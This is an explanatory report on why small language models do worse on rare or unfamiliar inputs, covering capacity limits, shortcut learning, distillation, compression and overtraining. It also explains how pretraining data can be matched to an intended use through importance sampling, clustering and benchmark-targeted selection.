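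Limited room for rare material does not explain why models are sensitive to typos or padding. A question with a typo usually calls for the same knowledge as the clean version. Typos reduced the Qwen3 models' odds by about the same proportion at every size, and quotation marks hurt the 8B model more than the 4B one. If limited room were the cause, we would expect smaller models to suffer more, even if badly misspelled text is itself rare in training data.

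### Limits on stored knowledge

A related explanation is that a small model has less room to store facts. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also cites a later estimate of about 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold about 250 megabytes of facts. Models store rare facts less efficiently. They stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training, instead of 1,000.

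Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that models close to capacity could not learn new information without overwriting older knowledge. Models with spare capacity could avoid nearly all forgetting by training on text they had generated themselves.

A small model can fail to learn rare facts even when it has the capacity to store many of them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave five facts, including a birthplace and an employer. In one run, biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the training text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of these facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

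Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by storing whatever reduces loss most per bit. General patterns in web text come first, and a fact about one person is worth storing only if it appears often enough. They trained a model with 410 million parameters on text that included biographies of 1.28 million people. It recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 30% of the text and about 80% when they made up 40%, because all the biographies were equally common and so became worth storing at nearly the same point.

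Removing biographies from the training data could even increase the number that a model learned. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the 410-million-parameter model went from recalling almost none to recalling 37% of the full set. It therefore had enough capacity for those facts even when it was trained on the full set. When they kept 62.5%, the model again recalled almost none.

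Both this account and Huang and colleagues' ranking treat learning as a competition in which frequent and useful material wins. Gu and colleagues apply the idea mainly to facts, though they found a similar threshold when models learned to calculate the slope of a line. In their experiments with biographies, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was proportional to about $1/M^{1.15}$, where $M$ is the model's size. For a model one tenth as large to learn a fact, the fact would need to appear about 14 times as often.

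Real models show a similar trend. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, and estimated how common each fact was from visits to the relevant Wikipedia page. Within each family, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular facts than smaller models did.

#### Do rare topics hurt small models more?

Larger models clearly know more about rare topics, but that doesn't prove that rarity hurts small models disproportionately. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

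$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

Their most common topic was climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and their rarest was preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The formula predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters will score 0.26 on the common topic and 0.04 on the rare one, and that a model with 405 billion will score 0.81 and 0.35. The small model's predicted score drops by fewer points than the large one's (22 against 47) but by a larger share (84% against 57%).

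On the rare topic, both the small and the large model keep about 12% of their odds on the common topic. The proportion is the same because the equation has separate terms for size and frequency but no term for their combination. Smith and colleagues' fit therefore doesn't rely on small models being especially weak on rare topics, but it explains only 60% of the variation in scores, so such a weakness could still exist in the data.

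Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model recalled more of the less-cited literature, as the competition account predicts. Citations and the number of works on a topic are only stand-ins for how often something appeared in training, and Smith and colleagues could not vary that frequency.

The number of rare facts a model can store may depend more on its total parameters than on how many are active at one time. Across 28 models, Smith and colleagues found that models which activate only some of their parameters followed the general trend when plotted by total size. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, which uses only a fraction of its 20 billion parameters at a time, might therefore store more rare facts than an ordinary model with 4 billion.

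### Learning from fewer examples

Larger models also learn more from each example, which researchers call sample efficiency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kaplan and colleagues' classic 2020 result that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. This matters most for rare material, because a model sees few examples of it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports that model size made less difference for facts that appeared often in the training text, while larger models learned infrequent facts more efficiently.

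More training can fix the problem if small models only learn rare material more slowly. But if common material keeps overwriting what they learn, more of the same data won't help, and the developer has to change the mix or use a larger model. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that both can happen, depending on how often the material appears. With 10 or more examples per batch, smaller models lagged behind larger ones but followed the same path. With one example per batch, they stopped improving.

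Gu and colleagues also tested whether training longer would help. Their 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost none of the biographies after 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original amount. As the biographies' share of the text fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially, so closing the gap this way might be impractical even if it is possible in principle.

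### Shortcuts

A model can also do badly on rare cases because it has learned a shortcut, a clue that usually gives the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In an image test called Waterbirds, most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. It then fails on the few waterbirds that appear on land. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), ordinary classifiers trained on this test were 89% accurate on images like the training data but only 32% accurate on the group of images they classified worst.

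Once the shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so training on them does little to teach the model the shape of the bird. Weak updates from common tasks helped in Huang and colleagues' networks because they left room for rare tasks, but here they are harmful because the common examples were also the main source of information about the bird's shape.

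Changing the goal of training can help. Li and colleagues trained models to predict the whole input from the label instead of the label from the input, so the models could not rely on the background alone. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds rose to 79%. On CivilComments, a test of spotting toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53% to 61%, but accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 91% to 80%.

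A larger model does not reliably avoid shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organizations and creative works, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. When they then asked about one kind of fact using another kind's pattern, scores fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the model with 1 billion parameters, from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion and from 0.94 to 0.40 at 13 billion. The largest model lost the most, but it scored higher than the smallest (0.84 against 0.53) when a question kept its subject and only the sentence pattern was new.

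In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in Tülu 3, a family of assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. One habit was giving unusually short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. All three models learned such habits, the smallest most consistently, but the strength of a habit had no clear relationship to model size.

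Older studies disagree about whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) reports that models with 13 billion parameters relied less on trivial patterns than models with 7 billion, but it measured which words the models attended to, not whether their answers were right. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts planted in a prompt. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), larger Llama 2 chat models also relied more on shortcuts when they answered directly, but when the models reasoned step by step, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller ones on most tests.

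## Does the way a small model is made matter as well as its size?

Two models of the same size, made from the same original, can fail at very different rates. NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters in two ways, then retrained both versions the same way. One version has half as many layers (the steps that process a text in turn), and the other has narrower layers. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that the version with fewer layers did slightly better on MMLU (61% against 58%) but much worse on GSM8K's arithmetic problems (30% against 52%).

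Size can't explain that gap. Developers often distill small models from larger ones, compress them, train them for an unusually long time, or train them on text that a larger model wrote. Failures that look like effects of size may come from any of these choices.

### What a distilled model copies

In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability $q(v)$ to every possible next token $v$, and the student learns to match these probabilities with its own, $p(v)$. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the token $x$ that really comes next, so the student's loss at that point is

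$$(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(-\ln p(x)\bigr) + \alpha \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the teacher. Ordinary training rewards only the token in the text, while the teacher's probabilities also carry information about which other tokens would have been plausible.

This kind of copying can make a small model more robust. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without a teacher. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With one 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's perplexity fell by 4.2% on new text from the same source and by 8.9% on 11 other collections, including legal documents and computer code. Even a teacher of the same size as the student, with the same amount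 of training, lowered perplexity by 1.0% and 3.5%, respectively. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best $\alpha$ after seeing the test results.

Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT from its written answers alone were less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. On tests of factual knowledge and coding, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

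Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 generated examples resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, raised the models' scores on that test close to ChatGPT's. An imitator could therefore look as good as the model it copies on the kinds of question in its training data and fail on others.

Newer small models trained on a larger model's outputs copy more than its style. DeepSeek fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples from its 671-billion-parameter model R1, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the fine-tuned 7B model with the model it started from, giving both many attempts at each problem. The fine-tuned model solved more problems no matter how many attempts both were given, which suggests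 that it had learned new ways of reasoning.

*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these students can still go wrong because their training solutions contain only steps the teacher wrote. Once a student writes something different, it has to continue from a point its training data barely covers, and errors can build up.

*Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models may solve problems like 5 − 2 = 3 but often fail on the inverse, 3 + 2 = 5, and that such limits are more severe in these models than in other models.

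A stronger teacher doesn't reliably fix this. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that 671B and 235B teachers often produced worse students than a 32B teacher, and that R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3B model. A student can also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a teacher overfitted to a specialist task produced students that did very well on that task but lost much of their ability elsewhere. A teacher tuned under tighter constraints produced more balanced students.

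One remedy is to choose solutions that the student could plausibly have written. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) collects problems that the student gets wrong and picks the correct solutions whose next steps the student is most likely to reproduce. Two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better with this method than with earlier ones, including on three tests unlike the training data. Their size had not changed, so some of their earlier failures must have come from the choice of training solutions.

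Distillation also complicates comparisons within a model family. Qwen3 8B learned its reasoning from Qwen3 235B, without the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used on the larger model.

### What compression removes first

Pruning removes parameters from a trained model or sets them to zero, while quantization only stores them less precisely. Both can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while making the model much worse on particular kinds of examples.

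For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but 637 of the 1,000 image categories gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average. The losses were concentrated in a few categories.

The images most affected by pruning were often unusual or hard. Human reviewers judged that 44% of them required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage came from faulty labels. Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks use much of their spare capacity for uncommon examples, which fits the explanation that having few parameters hurts performance most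 on rare material.

Pruning also made the networks more brittle. The heavily pruned networks were about 5% less accurate than the full ones on clean images, and 40% less accurate on images with one kind of speckled noise. Quantization to 8 bits did much less harm. The most compact 8-bit version significantly changed 119 of the 1,000 categories, and about 50 would pass that test by chance.

Language models show a similar pattern, and multi-step reasoning is among the first abilities to decline. The next table gives von Rad and colleagues' results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems. The last column gives the score on inputs with natural noise or from unfamiliar sources, as a percentage of the original model's score.

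| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU in 14 languages | Noisy or unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 56.0 | 100 |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | 61.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 54.2 | 99 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ method | 61.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 49.3 | 97 |
| Half the parameters pruned (Wanda) | 40.6 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 40.7 | 84 |
| Narrowed and distilled | 58.0 | 51.6 | 12.4 | 42.5 | 79 |

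Someone who tested only MMLU would see no harm from 4-bit quantization, even though the model lost about a third of its MATH-500 score. Small errors at each step may add up over a long solution. The loss also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 7B kept its GSM8K score at 4 bits and lost only about 3 points on MATH-500.

Quantization barely changed how well the model handled noisy or unfamiliar inputs (last column). The pruned model kept about 84% of its score both on these inputs and on knowledge tests overall, so it was less capable but not clearly more brittle. The narrowed model is more worrying because it kept 95% of its score on the knowledge tests but only 79% on the noisy or unfamiliar inputs.

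The abilities a pruned model loses depend partly on the text used to guide the pruning. These methods run sample text, usually ordinary web text, through the model to find which parameters matter. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the GSM8K score of one pruned Llama model rose from 37% to 55%, though the same change did not help quantized models. Retraining on a narrow sample can also cause problems. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that pruned models, most of them retrained on GSM8K, did reasonably well on that test but often answered science and common-sense questions with nonsense.

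#### Smaller models tolerate less compression

Compression can widen the gap between small and large models. Von Rad and colleagues found that pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept only 6 to 25% of their original GSM8K performance. Quantization reduced small models' performance by up to 30%.

A small model may stop working when compressed below 4 bits. *Saying, Not Knowing* tested whether models could use and define rare words after compression to roughly 2 bits. Before compression, Qwen2.5 3B correctly used 92% of the words and defined 89%. Afterward, both scores were zero. Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, with 3.8 billion parameters each, also collapsed. Some other models could still put a rare word in a sentence but could no longer define it. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that the 671-billion-parameter R1 still reasoned well at 2.51 bits and did better than the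 smaller models distilled from it. The two papers used different tests and compression methods, so this is only suggestive evidence that larger models withstand compression better.

These results matter for phones, which usually run compressed models, as Artificial Analysis' tests do. A study of a model's 16-bit version could therefore miss some of the failures that users would see.

Studies disagree about whether compression harms less common languages most. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in eight languages. In some languages with little training text or a non-Latin script, the models no longer produced valid answers. But von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in languages with little text. The sample text used for quantization may partly explain the different results. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026)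 reduced the damage to a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B by using sample text that covered several languages and included rare tokens. However, *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that the language of the sample mattered only at 2 bits.

### Very long training

A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers train small models for much longer, because the extra training improves the model without increasing the compute needed to run it. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

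More training normally improves a model, but it can also make the model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but worse afterwards. It scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on some tests of reasoning and knowledge, which put it level with a version trained on half as much text.

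To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. So although training improves the original model, it also increases the loss from any later change, and eventually the added loss outweighs the improvement.

This problem did not appear in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be safer, but those models had only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the problem in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. A fair test of size would need a 7B model trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

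Quantization is another change that may do more harm after long training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens and then quantized them. They found that the added loss $\delta$ followed the formula

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters, $P$ the number of bits after quantization, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would lose about as much as one with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

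This could be mistaken for an effect of size within a model family. The OLMo 2 models range from 1 to 32 billion parameters but were all trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, so the smallest had over 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. If the smallest were more fragile after quantization, that ratio might be the reason, rather than its size.

However, the amount of data may not be the cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed SmolLM3, a 3B model, through 11 trillion tokens of training. The damage from quantization stayed nearly constant for most of that time and jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. In their own 160-million-parameter model, quantization did about the same damage after 10 billion training tokens as after 100 billion, once the learning rate had fallen.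 They reproduced Kumar and colleagues' result with the original learning-rate schedule, but with another schedule the damage grew more slowly or not at all. Averaging the parameters from several points in training also reduced the damage. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of this fragility without making the model larger or training it less.

### Synthetic and textbook-style data

Training a small model on text written by a larger one can greatly improve its performance on a narrow task. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write 12.3 million problems similar to those in GSM8K's training set, with solutions as short Python programs. Fine-tuning on them raised a 1.3B model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%. The researchers then trained another 1.3B model, called a verifier, to recognize correct solutions. When the verifier chose the best of 48 attempts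 at each problem, the score reached 81.5%, higher than GPT-3.5's 77.4%.

Size mattered surprisingly little here. A model about a tenth the size, with 125 million parameters, scored 63.1% without a verifier after the same fine-tuning. There was no obvious sign that test problems had leaked into the training data, since only 22 of the 11 million training problems shared a run of 13 words with the test, though this check would miss paraphrases.

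There is much less evidence about how the model does on other problems. The only other test was SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems made by varying simpler ones, on which the 1.3B pair scored 75.6%. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but they give no score from before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the new data helped. SVAMP is also close to the target, since both contain short arithmetic problems in English. About a third of the training problems included irrelevant details, which may help the model handle such details in new problems. Python does the calculations, which should help with larger numbers, but neither feature would help with other kinds of questions.

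An older textbook-trained model shows what can happen just outside the training data. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a 1.3B coding model that failed a task when asked for a neural network with four layers instead of three. Adding `import torch` to the prompt tended to fix this. Its developers suspect that phi-1 handled longer prompts badly because most of its training exercises were short, which would be a problem with the data rather than the model's size.

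The style of synthetic data also matters. In experiments with over 1,000 models, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained only on generated textbooks had notably higher loss on many other kinds of text. Training on rephrased web pages did not cause a similar increase.

### What remains when the recipe is the same

Lu and Liu's ordinary models, trained without a teacher, allow an unusually clean test of size because they shared the same basic design and source of training text. They had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each size on six amounts of data. With 50 billion tokens, perplexity on the other 11 collections was 38% higher than on familiar text for the smallest model and 29% higher for the largest. With 300 billion tokens, the gap was 29% for the smallest model and 49% for the largest. The largest model still did best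 on both kinds of text.

The next table groups models that did about equally well on familiar text.

| Model size | Training tokens | Perplexity on familiar text | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 300 billion | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 1.7B | 50 billion | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| 8B | 10 billion | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| 1.7B | 300 billion | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| 8B | 30 billion | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| 3.8B | 300 billion | 8.3 | 10.9 |
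| 8B | 80 billion | 8.4 | 11.0 |

Apart from the 8B model with very little training, models with similar results on familiar text also had similar results on other text, whatever their size. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which made a broader comparison, also found that size had little or no effect on the relation between a model's loss on familiar and unfamiliar text. The choice of pretraining data had the largest effect. In the image results, larger classifiers likewise moved along the line but not above it.

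Perplexity is an average over many tokens, so it can be low even when a model fails on rare material, and it does not measure sensitivity to typos or prompt format. Huang and colleagues' models were also trained with a single recipe, and the larger ones kept learning rare tasks after the smaller ones had stopped. With the recipe fixed, the clearest benefits of size are better overall performance and more learning from rare examples. There is little sign that a larger model's performance drops less on unfamiliar text than its results on familiar text predict.

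## How is pretraining data matched to the intended use, and how much should it be?

Data matching means choosing or reweighting training text so that it resembles the inputs a model will receive in use. A larger model learns more of the rare material in its training data. Matching instead makes the useful material more common, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be a more efficient way to teach a task than building a larger model.

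Developers seldom have enough text from the intended use to pretrain on it alone. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, note that some applications can't collect more than a few million tokens, and 1 million tokens is about ten books. Most methods therefore use a small sample of text from the intended use to choose pretraining data from a huge general collection.

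### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to calculate an average over one distribution from samples of another. If $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of the general collection and $P_{\text{use}}$ that of the inputs in use, a model's average loss in use is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

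where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\ell(x)$ is the loss on text $x$, and $w(x)$ is the text's importance weight.

Suppose a general collection is 90% news and 10% medicine, but 60% of the inputs in use are medical. The weight is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for news and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for medicine. A model with a loss of 2 on news and 3 on medicine has an average loss of 2.1 on the collection. With the weights, the average is

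$$0.9 \times 0.44 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 6 \times 3 \approx 2.6,$$

which is the model's average loss in use. Training that lowers the weighted loss therefore lowers the loss in use, even though none of the text came from users.

A developer can apply the weights by drawing texts in the new proportions, so that 60% of the training text is medical. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying each text's loss by its weight, but training can be steadier because fewer steps go to texts with very low weights.

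Reweighting can't supply text that the collection lacks. If medicine made up only 0.1% of the collection, its weight would be 600, and the model might train on the same few texts over and over.

### Matching in the two-task example

In the invented example with tasks A and B, the training mix was 95% A and 5% B, but the two tasks were equally common in use. The weights, about 0.53 for A and 10 for B, make the training mix half A and half B. The table shows what networks of two widths keep with each mix.

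| Width | Training mix (A/B) | Features of A | Features of B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95/5 | 3 | 0 | 0.103 | 1.464 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 50/50 | 2 | 1 | 0.214 | 0.464 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 95/5 | 4 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.464 | 0.252 |
| 5 | 50/50 | 3 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.214 | 0.158 |

With the half-and-half mix, a feature of A and a feature of B tie for the last available slot in each network, and the table lists the feature of A in that slot.

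Matching the pretraining data to the intended use cuts the loss on that use by 57% for the width-3 network and by 37% for the width-5 network. The narrower network gains more because it had learned nothing about B. Both networks get worse at A, and the narrower one's loss there roughly doubles.

In this example, matching the data can reduce loss more than adding width. A network of width 4 trained on the half-and-half mix would keep two features of each task and have a loss of 0.214 in use, compared with 0.232 for a network of width 6 trained on the original mix.

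The match doesn't have to be exact. At width 3, B's strongest feature replaces A's third as soon as B makes up more than 10% of the training data, and every mix from there up to half-and-half leads to the same loss in use. Raising B's share from 5% to just over 10% would therefore bring the full benefit. Real text has far more features, so the gains would come more gradually, but a rough match may still bring most of the benefit.

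### Resampling by cluster

Nobody knows the probability of each document, so Grangier and colleagues estimate the weights for groups of similar documents. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert every document in the general collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the documents into clusters with similar embeddings.
2. Assign the target sample to the same clusters and count how much of it falls in each.
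3. Draw training text from the general collection so that the clusters appear in the target's proportions.

Each cluster's weight is its share of the target sample divided by its share of the general collection. This weighting assumes that general and target text within a cluster are interchangeable. If a hospital's notes fall in the same cluster as wellness blogs, for example, the model will train on the blogs.

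In their experiments, they specialized a 126-million-parameter model for each of nine domains, including legal texts, film subtitles and medical abstracts. The general collection was C4, a large set of English web text, which they divided into 1,024 clusters. For each domain, they used 1, 8 or 64 million tokens of target text and tried several pretraining budgets. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on the target text.

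With 1 million target tokens, a small model pretrained on ordinary C4 text reached an average perplexity of 18.2, and a model with 771 million parameters reached 14.4. A small model pretrained on text matched to the target did slightly better than the larger model and used at most 130 hours of GPU time, compared with up to 650 for the larger model. With more target text, the larger model did better than the matched small model, though matching still gave the best small model.

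When Grangier and colleagues included the teacher's training in the total budget, distillation from the larger model looked much less attractive, because other ways of training a small model gave lower perplexity for the same budget. Distillation may still make sense for a company that already has a suitable teacher.

Matching requires a separate pretraining run for each new domain. At 130 hours per run, 50 domains would take 6,500 hours. To avoid this, the researchers designed a *projected network*, a large network from which they can calculate a separate small model for each cluster. They train it once, for up to 650 hours, and can then fine-tune one of the small models for a new domain in about a minute. The fine-tuned model performs somewhat worse than one with matched pretraining.

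These results are all perplexities, and they cover only one size of small model. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and to multiple-choice tests. Matching helped at every size. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a matched model with 1.3 billion parameters beat an unmatched one with 6.7 billion.

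The table shows accuracy for the 1.3-billion-parameter models. The last column measures how well they distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

| Pretraining text matched to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Judging solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| ARC | 71.3 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | 63.4 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 65.2 |
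| Judging solutions | 42.4 | 23.4 | 26.4 | 70.1 |
| All three | 68.6 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 70.9 |

Matching the pretraining data to MMLU, which covers many subjects, improved every score. Matching it to the narrower test of judging solutions lowered the ARC-Easy score by 16 points. Matching it to all three was a good compromise and, a little surprisingly, gave the best score for judging solutions.

With few clusters, each one mixes many kinds of text, so the assumption that its contents are interchangeable is less plausible. With too many, a small target sample is not enough to estimate how common each cluster is. About 260,000 clusters usually worked best. With 16.7 million, the model overfitted, predicting MMLU's training questions better than its test questions.

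A developer can also save money by matching only the end of pretraining. Matching only the last 10% of training steps gave an MMLU score of 32.9%, compared with 33.4% for matching throughout and 31.0% for fine-tuning an unmatched model. All these scores are fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the comparison would be more convincing with a stronger model.

### Selecting by loss, words or neurons

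Another approach compares two small language models. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, trained one model on general text and fine-tuned a copy of it on the target sample. Each candidate text $x$ gets the score

$$\text{loss}_{\text{general}}(x) - \text{loss}_{\text{tuned}}(x),$$

and the method keeps the texts with the highest scores. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on one page from 3.2 to 2.9 and on another from 2.0 to 1.95. The first page wins, although both models find it harder, because tuning on the target helped more with it. The score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, so it closely resembles an importance weight.

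The two scoring models, with 150 million parameters each, chose training text for a model with 1.2 billion. That model matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens while using 25 times less data when the target was books, and 11 times less when it was a set of eight multiple-choice tests. These figures exclude the computation used for selection, in which both scoring models must process many candidates for every text they keep. The method also scores each text separately, so it doesn't prevent near-duplicates.

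Even word counts carry a lot of the signal. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a training set's word frequencies fit those of a target:

$$-\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w),$$

where $Q(w)$ and $P(w)$ are the shares of word $w$ in the target and the training set. A lower value means a closer fit. They kept the 20% of documents that best fitted a group of seven tests and trained models on 70 billion tokens of them. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, average accuracy on the seven tests was 61.9% with this filter and 59.1% with random selection at 1.3 billion parameters. At 3.3 billion, the scores were 64.6% and 62.8%. On four other tests, the filter's advantage was only about 0.8 points at each size.

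*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranks documents by whether they activate the same influential neurons in a model as the target examples do, and reports an average improvement of 4.9% over random selection on six tests.

### Matching to test questions

The most extensive experiment is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for which researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects web documents that resemble the questions in chosen tests. It works as follows:

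1. A separate model makes embeddings of the test questions and of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the collection.
2. Each question ranks the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. A simple, fast classifier learns to recognize the top 10% of the sample from their words, and then scores the whole collection. The language model trains on the highest-scoring text, normally the top 10% of tokens.

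Taking each document's best rank across questions gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for rewarding documents that ranked well for many questions. A document about one medieval king is useful for a question about that king even if it is irrelevant to every other question. By the same reasoning, data matched to users' requests should probably treat each request as its own target, because common requests could hide rare ones in an average.

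BETR also differs from importance sampling in that it selects documents close to each question instead of copying the target's proportions. The researchers gave all ten of their main target tests equal numbers of questions.

The study used two web collections, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, and evaluated the models on the same ten tests. To avoid training on the answers, it took its targets from the tests' training questions and removed passages from DCLM-RefinedWeb that overlapped with the test questions. Switching the targets to the test questions changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points, so leaked test information probably doesn't explain the gains.

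BETR needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than the best existing filters to reach the same accuracy, and 4.7 times less than unfiltered text. A model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb, scored an average of 66.5 with BETR, 64.8 with the strong general-purpose filter DCLM-Baseline, and 63.3 with no filter.

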